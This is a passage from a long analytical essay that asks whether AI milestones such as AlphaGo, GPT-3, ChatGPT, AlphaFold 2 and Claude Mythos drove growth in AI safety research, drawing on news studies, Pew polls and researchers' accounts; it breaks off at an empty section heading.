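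In South Korea the AlphaGo match was a national event. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said that many people drank alcohol on the night of a defeat. Two days after the match, the government announced that it would invest one trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020, according to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*. President Park Geun-hye said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI before it was too late, by which she meant too late to compete. If the investment were spread evenly over five years, the annual amount would be about 26 times the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of global spending on AI safety in 2016.

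The match may have caused less of this than the dates suggest. Slashdot's *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'* quotes a report in *Nature* that it was not immediately clear whether the money was new or already set aside for AI. The plan included a research centre with Samsung, LG, Hyundai and the internet company Naver, which Gizmodo Australia reported was already in preparation. A government can hardly design a programme this size in two days. AlphaGo more likely gave officials a good moment to announce, and perhaps enlarge, a programme they already wanted.

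Korean newspapers did discuss the risks of AI. *신문기사에 나타난 인공지능 담론에 대한 주제범주 분석*, a Korean study of 525 articles from two daily papers between January 2016 and June 2017, singles out three problems to solve: job losses, harm from errors or misuse, and how schools should prepare people for an age of AI. Concerns about errors and misuse overlap with those of AI safety, but a reader worried about jobs would have had more reason to support the government's investment than to oppose it.

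China's response came later, and its causes are harder to establish. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. A popular account calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending more on science. Some direct evidence supports this. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role in the plan, Quartz reported. In a book extract published by Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee notes that the plan appeared less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

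But AlphaGo was at most one of several causes of China's AI plan. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, as saying that searches for "artificial intelligence" on the Chinese search engine Baidu jumped after the Lee Sedol match. They jumped similarly later in 2016, when the Obama administration published three reports on AI, which led some Chinese officials to conclude that the United States was far ahead in planning. The Diplomat (2018) accepts that AlphaGo was part of the reason for the plan, but notes that the plan resembles an earlier proposal from the technology industry. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* offers several readings of the plan, including two that don't require a shock from abroad: that it was a legacy of central planning, or that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who drafted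 it.

The government also restricted the audience for the match closest in time to the plan, the 2017 games against Ke Jie. Lawfare reported that official media covered the games but censors banned live streaming. If the games influenced the plan, it was probably through what officials and their advisers thought of them, since the government was trying to limit public excitement rather than responding to it.

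In both South Korea and China, a foreign company had beaten a national champion or threatened to, and the government responded by building more AI. Birkland's work helps explain this response. Industry groups and science ministries already had proposals for AI investment when AlphaGo won, much as Congress had spent years on oil-spill bills before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Nobody of similar standing in either country seems to have had a plan for AI safety ready.

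### ChatGPT in the news and in the polls

The news response to ChatGPT was large, and it reached the countries where the safety field was already established. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites for the six months before and the six months after the release. The number of articles that mentioned AI rose from an average of 132 a month to 842. Some of this increase may come from the method, since they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and used "ChatGPT" as one of their search terms, but this is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

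The share of articles containing language about danger, such as warnings, risks, crime or weapons, also rose modestly, from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% afterwards. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mainly because there were so many more articles about AI. A reader was therefore far more likely to come across a worrying article about AI in 2023.

Ryazanov and colleagues then had two people separately judge 200 of the danger-related sentences from each period. Both judges found that the share of sentences presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences. Many of these new fears were therefore not about loss of control, though broad talk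 of "AI risk" may have made readers more receptive to the field's arguments. The articles run to the end of May 2023, so they also cover the release of GPT-4 and that spring's open letters.

Polls suggest that the public became more worried, but not immediately. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short explanation of them, so the table's first row is not strictly comparable with the rest.

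| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and concern about AI had barely changed since 2021. By August 2023 it was 14 percentage points higher. The release alone evidently did not alarm people. They became concerned over the following months, as they read about chatbots, tried them and heard prominent people warn about them. The poll can't show how much each of these contributed.

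About half of adults have remained concerned since then, through three years of rapid progress that included Olympiad gold medals and the first proofs of open problems. Downs's theory predicts a decline, which hasn't happened so far, although a poll about feelings doesn't measure how much attention people are paying. The number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences kept growing from 2023 to 2025 even though public concern didn't, so rising concern can't explain the growth. At most, people might have kept entering the field each year because concern stayed at a higher level.

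Young adults are an exception to the plateau, and they matter because they include many of the field's future recruits. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in December 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Their fears seem to be largely about work. In 2026, 73% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Another Pew Research Center report (2026) finds that majorities of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. That is closer to the field's own view, but people worried only about employment would say the same.

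A rough calculation suggests that public worry about AI is only weakly connected to safety work. A 14-point rise in worry among American adults represents about 37 million people, while the field's full-time workforce grew by about 700 worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Even if all 700 were newly worried Americans, only about one in 50,000 of the newly worried would have joined the field. At that rate, who worries and whether they can find a job or a grant probably matter more than how many people worry. A poll that shows no change also can't rule out an effect, because it would not detect a few hundred determined people.

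Publicity better explains the founding of organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy. New ones were most common in 2023 and 2024 and much rarer in 2025. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* describes a similar pattern, in which most activity happens during the peak of concern or just after it. Lists always miss some of the newest organisations, so the drop in 2025 may be smaller than it appears.

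### Growth while few people were watching

The founding of technical safety organisations followed almost the opposite pattern to news coverage of AI. Studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues show that coverage began to rise sharply between 2014 and 2016. In one study, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in 2018. Another found that coverage in leading English-language outlets declined after that year. Hardly any technical safety organisations started in 2018 and 2019, around when they should have been most common if publicity drove technical safety work. The surge came in 2021 and 2022.

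"Few people were watching" is true only in relative terms. Coverage in 2022 was heavy by the standards of the 1990s, but it was a small fraction of what came next, and Pew's figures for concern hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. A delayed response to the publicity of 2016 to 2018 could explain a few cases, if students who read about AlphaGo at 18 were ready to start organisations at 23. But it fits poorly with two of the organisations founded in 2021, which former OpenAI staff helped start, because those staff did not need press coverage to learn about language models.

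Technical safety work can therefore grow quickly without much public attention. There is no similar example in government, where the new AI safety institutes and programmes all came after ChatGPT, when coverage and concern were both high. Officials may need a publicised event before they act, but they may then spend the money on more AI instead of safety, as South Korea did with its trillion won.

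## Whether people could use the system themselves

Millions of people watched Watson and AlphaGo but could not try either system. Anyone with an account could question ChatGPT at length for free and judge its abilities for themselves. Comparing ChatGPT with its predecessor, GPT-3, is one way to check how much this access mattered, because at first only selected applicants could use GPT-3.

### From a waiting list to a free web page

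In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. People had to request access, and *MIT Technology Review*, in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, described OpenAI as "drip-feeding the software to selected people". By September the company had received tens of thousands of applications, according to its announcement of a licensing deal with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

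Approval also depended on what the applicant wanted to build. When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) said it would review every product before it went live, and warned that products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot is such a product, so in 2020 OpenAI was wary of letting customers build something like ChatGPT, which it released itself in 2022. Most people who came across GPT-3 probably did so in another company's app. VentureBeat reports that by March 2021 more than 300 apps used GPT-3 and it produced 4.5 billion words a day.

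The waiting list ended in November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately. It also improved the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts without writing code. So for a year before ChatGPT, people could already type questions to an OpenAI model, but they had to know that the page existed, sign up for a developer service and pay for anything beyond light use. OpenAI said it had tens of thousands of developers.

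### How little the model changed

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT followed ten months later and was technically very similar. OpenAI's launch post (2022) calls the two "sibling" models and says that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) adds that the GPT-3.5 series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*) that ChatGPT and InstructGPT had the same underlying language model and that his team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

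The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, wasn't new either. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate a reply, and adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher predicted ratings. InstructGPT had been trained the same way, with slightly different data.

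| | GPT-3 (2020) | InstructGPT (January 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | No | Yes | Yes, by the same methods |
| How people used it | A prompt, often with a few worked examples | A written instruction | A conversation |
| Who could use it | Approved applicants | Developers in supported countries | Anyone with an account |
| Price | Paid | Paid | Free |

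InstructGPT is a better comparison for ChatGPT than GPT-3 is. More than two years of improvements separate GPT-3 from ChatGPT, so a stronger reaction to ChatGPT could simply be a reaction to a better model. With InstructGPT, OpenAI sold nearly the same ability to developers for ten months, and public concern about AI barely changed. OpenAI then offered that ability as a chat on a free web page, and the reaction was enormous. Something about access must explain most of the difference, but this comparison doesn't show how much was due to the price, the chat format, or the news coverage that followed.

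OpenAI's own staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn and revived it only when more specialised products failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which staff bet on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000. People at OpenAI had been using such models for years, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on the release, said "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

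### How many people used it

ChatGPT reached 1 million users in five days, ten times the highest guess in the betting pool. The well-known estimate of 100 million users by the end of its second month came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Two people with knowledge of the figures told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users at that point, a number Willison considers much more reliable. Even 30 million is hundreds of times the number of developers who had used OpenAI's models a year earlier.

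ChatGPT use then kept growing for years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they used it when asked a slightly different question. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) put OpenAI's total weekly users at 1.2 billion.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

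If using a system changes people's minds, some of those who moved into safety work should mention that it changed theirs. The best-documented cases are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Both began to warn about the technology in 2023.

Bengio had encountered the arguments for AI risk long before ChatGPT. He had supervised David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES* and was already worried about AI risk as a student. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of advanced AI. In his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but kept working as before. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries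 away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he grew more impressed and concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main ability still missing. He had spent more than two years on his own method that might provide that ability, so he now believed the gap could close soon. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

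He signed the March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs, and told WNYC Studios he did so because of the rapid rise of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable. TIME reported that by that autumn he intended to move his work towards technical safety research.

Bengio's path from using a chatbot to working on safety is well documented, but the chatbot was only one part of it. In Obsolete's interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he attributes the change to two things together. Russell had convinced him that the problem was hard, and "the reality of GPT" convinced him that it was near. Someone who had never read Russell might have used ChatGPT just as much and concluded only that it was useful. Bengio also gave this account after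 he had become a public figure on the subject, when a clear turning point makes a better story than a gradual change.

Hinton's account gives ChatGPT less credit. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he said the system that shocked him was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton worked at Google, which he said had built chatbots long before ChatGPT and held them back, so he didn't need a public release to see what such models could do.

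He also had a theoretical reason. For most of his career he had assumed that the brain was better than any machine that imitated it. TIME (2023) dates his change of mind to a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he decided that digital intelligence might already be the better kind and only needed to be larger. Many copies of a model can run at once and share what each one learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as saying, "Whenever one learns anything, all the others know it." This argument depends on how computers work, so a person could accept it without using a chatbot.

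ChatGPT also affected Hinton. In a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, which Scanlan republished with Rothman's comments, Joshua Rothman wrote that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used it. Rothman's example is a pun Hinton made about Fox News after the channel asked him for an interview about AI. ChatGPT explained both meanings, which astonished Hinton. The profile doesn't date the exchange, and the interview request could well have come after he was already alarmed. A University of Toronto summary of a later talk mentions both ChatGPT and PaLM among his reasons, along with the advantages of copying digital systems.

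### What use does to most people's concern

Bengio and Hinton are unusual users. Among ordinary users, the available evidence mostly points towards less concern.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, a 2026 survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that 75% of those who used AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Non-users also worried slightly more about job security and bias, but more than 70% of both groups had concerns about security and privacy. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found a similar split, with most users positive about the technology's impact and most non-users negative. But only 6.5% of its participants were non-users, so its findings about them are unreliable.

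Surveys like these can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimistic people are keener to use it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) builds its analysis around the second possibility, treating worry about AI's effects on society as a predictor of how often people use it.

For the experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals with university degrees in January and February 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot. Each participant completed two writing tasks typical of their job. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it, while the other half signed up for an unrelated text editor. On the second task, 80% of the ChatGPT group used the chatbot, compared with about 10 to 20% of the other group.

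Access to ChatGPT made participants both more concerned and more excited about what AI would do to their occupations. Overall optimism rose by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. All of these effects had disappeared when Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again two weeks later, and they were still absent after two months. At two months, however, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the comparison group. The feelings faded even though the difference in use remained, which suggests that they came from the novelty of a first encounter. The questions were about people's jobs, so the effect on fear of losing control of AI could be different.

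National polls don't show users becoming calmer or more alarmed over time. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed, and the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young people have more reason to worry about entry-level jobs, so their attitudes may have little to do with how much they use AI.

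If the average effect of using a chatbot is small, short-lived or reassuring, ChatGPT can't have expanded the safety field by alarming its users in general. It could still have expanded the field by reaching tens of millions of people, since a few hundred recruits would matter in a field that small.

### Chatbots as research material

Being able to use a system can also lead to safety work without changing anyone's mind. Researchers need access to a language model to test whether it will help with a crime and how to stop it from doing so. Access was hard to get in 2020. OpenAI's academic access programme for GPT-3 had tens of thousands of applicants, but it admitted very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

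ChatGPT removed most of these obstacles, and OpenAI encouraged people to look for faults. Its launch post asked for examples of harmful output and announced a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Experiments that require thousands of automated queries became cheaper too. Willison's *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* notes that in March 2023 OpenAI began selling developers a chat model at a tenth of the price of what had been its most powerful GPT-3 model.

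The topics of safety papers suggest that being able to use the systems mattered a good deal. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, 286 were mainly about red-teaming and 199 about safeguards. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine about control, which means preventing an untrusted model from causing harm. Many of the new authors were evidently studying faults in chatbots they could use. Some may also have been worried about future systems, which the topics alone wouldn't show. A lot of work on control appears outside these conferences.

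Some kinds of research need more than a chat page, though. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in the same set, with 657 papers. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, which neither ChatGPT nor the API provided. ChatGPT may have made people want to do this work, but researchers outside the large companies needed models they could download, such as the Llama models that Meta began to share with researchers in February 2023.

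The jump in safety papers after ChatGPT is therefore real growth in safety work, but weaker evidence of alarm than it looks.

### AlphaFold 2, AlphaGo and Claude Mythos

AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence that letting people use a system is not enough to increase safety work. DeepMind published its code in 2021, and far more outside researchers have used its database of predictions to study proteins than had tried GPT-3. A correct protein structure gives no reason to think the program might deceive someone or escape control, and a faulty prediction is a problem for biologists rather than safety researchers. Safety work also did not surge after November 2019, when OpenAI let anyone download the full version of GPT-2, which it had held back for nine months.

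It is harder to tell whether direct use is necessary. Almost nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaGo, and spending on safety stayed close to its earlier trend after the match, which is consistent with use being necessary. But the technical organisations founded in 2021 are a counterexample, at least for insiders. Although GPT-3 had a waiting list for most of that year, the founders who came from OpenAI didn't need an invitation to use it, and Hinton didn't need one to see PaLM.

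Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent test of whether outsiders will respond to a system they can't use. Anthropic announced the general-purpose model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies would get access to strengthen their defences, because Anthropic feared that the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic published. Willison (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

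The reaction was substantial. About 50 organisations had access at first, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. The American government also intervened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that export controls made a successor, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time, and that some American organisations regained access after the government approved it.

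Companies and officials can evidently respond to a model that the public has never used. This is easier when the model finds a security flaw than with most other results, because the software's maker can confirm the flaw without knowing anything about the model. Still, the people who did most of the work had access to the model themselves. Much of that work was also ordinary computer security, done by organisations that already employed people for it. It may have prevented severe harm from AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone joined the AI safety field.

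In late June 2026, about eleven weeks after the announcement, Pew Research Center found that American adults were hardly more concerned about AI than a year earlier. It is too early to look for an effect on research because the available counts of papers and organisations cover only work that began before the announcement.

Later data may not settle the question either, because the restriction didn't last in its original form. Anthropic went on to release its Claude Fable models much more widely, with safeguards that block or limit them on risky tasks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone who takes up safety work in 2027 because of Mythos will probably have used Fable.

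## How general the system appeared

Narrow systems such as AlphaFold 2 give people little reason to fear losing control of AI, because the usual arguments for that fear concern systems that can act in many areas of life. If generality explains the growth of the safety field, people should have taken up safety work after milestones that looked like steps towards a general system, and not after narrow ones.

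*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, explains that the makers of a general system would have to check what it is trying to do, because they could not check its behaviour in every case. The designer of a toaster or a nuclear reactor can list the events that might happen inside it and make each one harmless. Deep Blue's programmers could not do this, because they could not predict its moves. They could still be confident that the moves would tend to win, and a bad move could do no damage outside the game. A general system would act in thousands of situations, including some that its designers never imagined, and its mistakes would not be confined to a game.

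### One method, many separate systems

"General" can describe a finished system or the method that produced it, and the two often differ. Mnih and colleagues' method worked across many Atari games with the same design and settings for each, but every trained network was about as narrow as Deep Blue. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that had learned one game could not play another well. In a follow-up study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), each game took about a week of training on a single graphics processor.

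| Milestone | What one finished system could do | Where the method had worked by then |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Play chess | Chess |
| DeepMind's Atari player | Play one video game | Seven games in 2013, dozens by 2015 |
| AlphaGo | Play Go | Go, with related methods for Atari games |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predict the shapes of proteins | Proteins |
| GPT-3 | Many tasks involving text | Text, including computer code |
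| ChatGPT | Many tasks involving text | Text, including computer code |

How much a general method matters depends on how one expects AI to advance. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the thinking of the foundation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) described two common expectations and considered it an open question which was right. Many people he spoke to assumed that progress would take a very large number of specialised insights, so that reading scientific papers and designing experiments might need entirely different programs. In that case, a program winning at Go is almost no evidence about when a program will do science. Others thought that a few broadly applicable methods could bring rapid progress on many tasks at once, which would mean that a win at Go might be good evidence.

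### The Atari player and the sale of DeepMind

DeepMind posted its first Atari paper in December 2013, and in January 2014 Google bought the company, reportedly for about $500 million. DeepMind had about 50 employees and no commercial product. Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) treated the Atari paper as an indication of the company's progress. DeepMind's website advertised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014).

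In *Where's Google going next?*, a TED conversation two months after the purchase, Google's chief executive, Larry Page (2014), showed the program boxing on an Atari. He found the example exciting "because it's one program that can do a lot of different things", and he imagined applying the same kind of intelligence to people's schedules. The same method could learn different games, but the network that had learned to box couldn't have played the others well or managed a schedule.

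The sale also reportedly required Google to create an ethics board, although it was unclear what that would mean in practice, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. Someone in the negotiations evidently took the risks seriously, but probably not because of the Atari result. The founders had been trying to build general-purpose AI since 2010, three years before the paper, so they had reason to think about its dangers from the start. An ethics board inside one company is also not much growth for a research field.

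In February 2015 DeepMind published a program's results on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) called the program "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent". It beat earlier learning programs on 43 of the games and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49. *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience* (Gibney, 2015) overstated the second result, reporting that the program could beat a professional at more than half of the games. Readers of the news could easily have thought the program was stronger and more versatile than it was.

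### AlphaGo as a narrow system and a general method

When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016, the program had beaten the European champion but had not yet played Lee Sedol. Experts already disagreed about how much it meant outside Go. *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016) described the methods as general-purpose and said they might one day help with climate modelling or disease analysis. Hassabis had an interest in promoting DeepMind, but Francesca Rossi, who worked at its rival IBM, also thought the techniques seemed general enough for uses beyond games. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) includes her reaction and that of the AI researcher Bart Selman, who considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with search.

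Yudkowsky went further and called the news a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, which he said Deep Blue's victory and robotic cars were not. He quoted DeepMind's description of how well the neural networks played without looking ahead at all. A member of the web forum Hubski, user-inactivated, copied his statement into a discussion of the news.

Others saw AlphaGo as just a program that played a board game. Business Insider, drawing on the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, wrote that even a win over Lee would mean only that the program was extremely good at Go. After the match, Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the result "a relatively narrow achievement" and compared specialised programs to hand tools, which do one job better by doing others worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo’s win could mean* similarly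 argued that winning one game with fixed rules is a tiny part of what people do.

Much of this disagreement arose because sceptics were judging the finished system, which could only play Go, while enthusiasts were judging its method, which was more widely useful than Deep Blue's. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen explains the difference between the two machines. Deep Blue's programmers wrote a formula for scoring chess positions that combined more than 8,000 factors. One factor lowered the value of a rook behind a pawn of its own colour, but by less if the pawn could move out of the way by capturing a piece. The formula would not help with any other problem, and decades of attempts to write a comparable one for Go had failed. AlphaGo instead used what its network had learned from human games and self-play to estimate how likely each position was to lead to a win.

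Networks that learn in this way had already learned Atari games and artistic styles, so Nielsen saw AlphaGo as the leading edge of a wider development. But he warned against concluding that general AI must be close. "Intuition" covers many mental activities, and a network that reproduces some of them may be useless at others. People could have made a similar argument that general AI was close from the early chess programs, because searching through huge numbers of possibilities was once thought to be a foundation of intelligence, but search alone turned out to be nowhere near enough.

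Some people in the safety field used DeepMind's progress to argue for their cause. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was published by what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent large-scale suffering. It cited the Atari player, AlphaGo and DeepMind's savings on data-centre cooling, and concluded that the company's algorithms had "already reached an impressive level of general applicability" because researchers didn't have to start from scratch each time. A later note in the text confirms that this sentence dates from 2016. The essay also acknowledged that recent progress might be due to a few important but limited insights, and could then slow down. Its writers were already worried about AI, so the essay shows how they argued rather than what had convinced them.

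Karnofsky's account is better evidence that apparent generality affected funding, because he was explaining how Open Philanthropy chose its priorities. On 6 May 2016, less than two months after the match, he announced that the foundation planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He wrote that without that estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area but would have ranked lower. He supported the estimate partly by arguing that deep learning looked like a simple approach that worked in many fields, and that a few more advances of similar breadth might be enough for transformative AI.

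AlphaGo was a small part of this argument. The list it appeared in also covered image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks, such as playing Atari games. Watson's *Jeopardy!* win was left out because, although it might seem significant to outsiders, it did not meet the advisers' standard of impressing academic researchers. Karnofsky had also spent about a year looking into the question, so he started before AlphaGo became public. The gradual success of one method in many fields seems to have persuaded him more than any single demonstration.

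### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

People mostly saw AlphaFold 2 as a triumph of biology, though they could have taken it as proof that DeepMind's methods worked far from games, as Hassabis had hoped in 2016. Biologists had posed the problem, judged the predictions, and were the ones who could use them. DeepMind had also built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into the design, which gave people a technical reason to see it as a specialised tool.

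A narrow system could still be relevant to the field's concerns. Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI to include systems that speed up one highly important area of science and are limited elsewhere. AlphaFold 2 was far from transformative in this sense, but someone who took the definition seriously in 2020 had a reason to pay attention to the system. The lack of any visible response suggests that most people in the field were watching for general systems.

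GPT-3 was general in a way that AlphaGo and the Atari player were not, because a single trained model could do many different tasks. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add another English sentence, and GPT-3 would often translate it. Researchers call this few-shot learning. The numbers inside the model stayed the same, so the next user could ask it for a summary or computer code.

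Some insiders connected GPT-3 with an earlier argument about whether powerful AI would need a complicated design. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, had noted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero replaced two neural networks with one and was still the strongest version yet. He took this as evidence for his side of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on the post that much the same applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power beat more specialised programs without extra training for each task. If size and computing power had made these models so general, still larger models would plausibly do more.

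People often see the founding of Anthropic as a result of this line of thought. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Dario and Daniela Amodei started the company in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021. Paul Christiano left around the same time and started the Alignment Research Center. The departures came within about a year of GPT-3's release, which fits the idea that the model had convinced people that scaling would continue and safety work was urgent.

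But GPT-3 probably did not give them the idea. OpenAI had spent heavily on a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, which makes sense only if the people in charge already expected larger models to be much better. Dario Amodei was also one of the three technical advisers Karnofsky relied on most in 2016, when their views already pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. GPT-3 is more likely to have strengthened his belief than to have created it. A disagreement about how OpenAI should be run could have caused the same departures at the same time.

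GPT-3 doesn't account for all the other new groups of 2021 either. Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, expanded that year but appears to have started in 2019, before GPT-3. Jaan Tallinn's grants also rose sharply in 2021, mostly because of a pledge he had made in 2020 and the rising price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. GPT-3 better explains why many of the new groups studied language models than why so many started at once.

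### The AI effect

Some people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of chess, which people considered the height of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In 1997 the columnist Charles Krauthammer thought Deep Blue had played like a human. By the time of AlphaGo, the World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) attributed Deep Blue's victory to "sheer computing power", and the Prindle Institute's *The Artificial Intelligence of Google’s AlphaGo* attributed it largely to brute force.

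The contrast is between different writers, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The later writers were also explaining why AlphaGo was special, which gave them a reason to make Deep Blue sound crude. Brute force is an incomplete description of Deep Blue, which also depended on thousands of pieces of chess knowledge. Even during AlphaGo's match, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg expected its victory to seem less impressive over time in the same way, remarking in Le Roux (2016), *Rise of the Machines*, that "the dramatic symbol quickly becomes commonplace".

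The AI effect is sometimes justified. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), the safety researcher Richard Ngo observed that AI had met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Someone who thought only a general intelligence could play chess well should be less impressed by chess programs after learning otherwise. Discounting Deep Blue was partly a reasonable response to learning how it worked.

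The AI effect alone can't explain why some milestones led to growth in safety work and others did not, because people can discount any milestone as not requiring real intelligence. The effect may be weaker for general systems. A critic who decides that writing a sonnet takes no intelligence still has to account for ChatGPT's ability to correct code.

### Generality and the growth of the field

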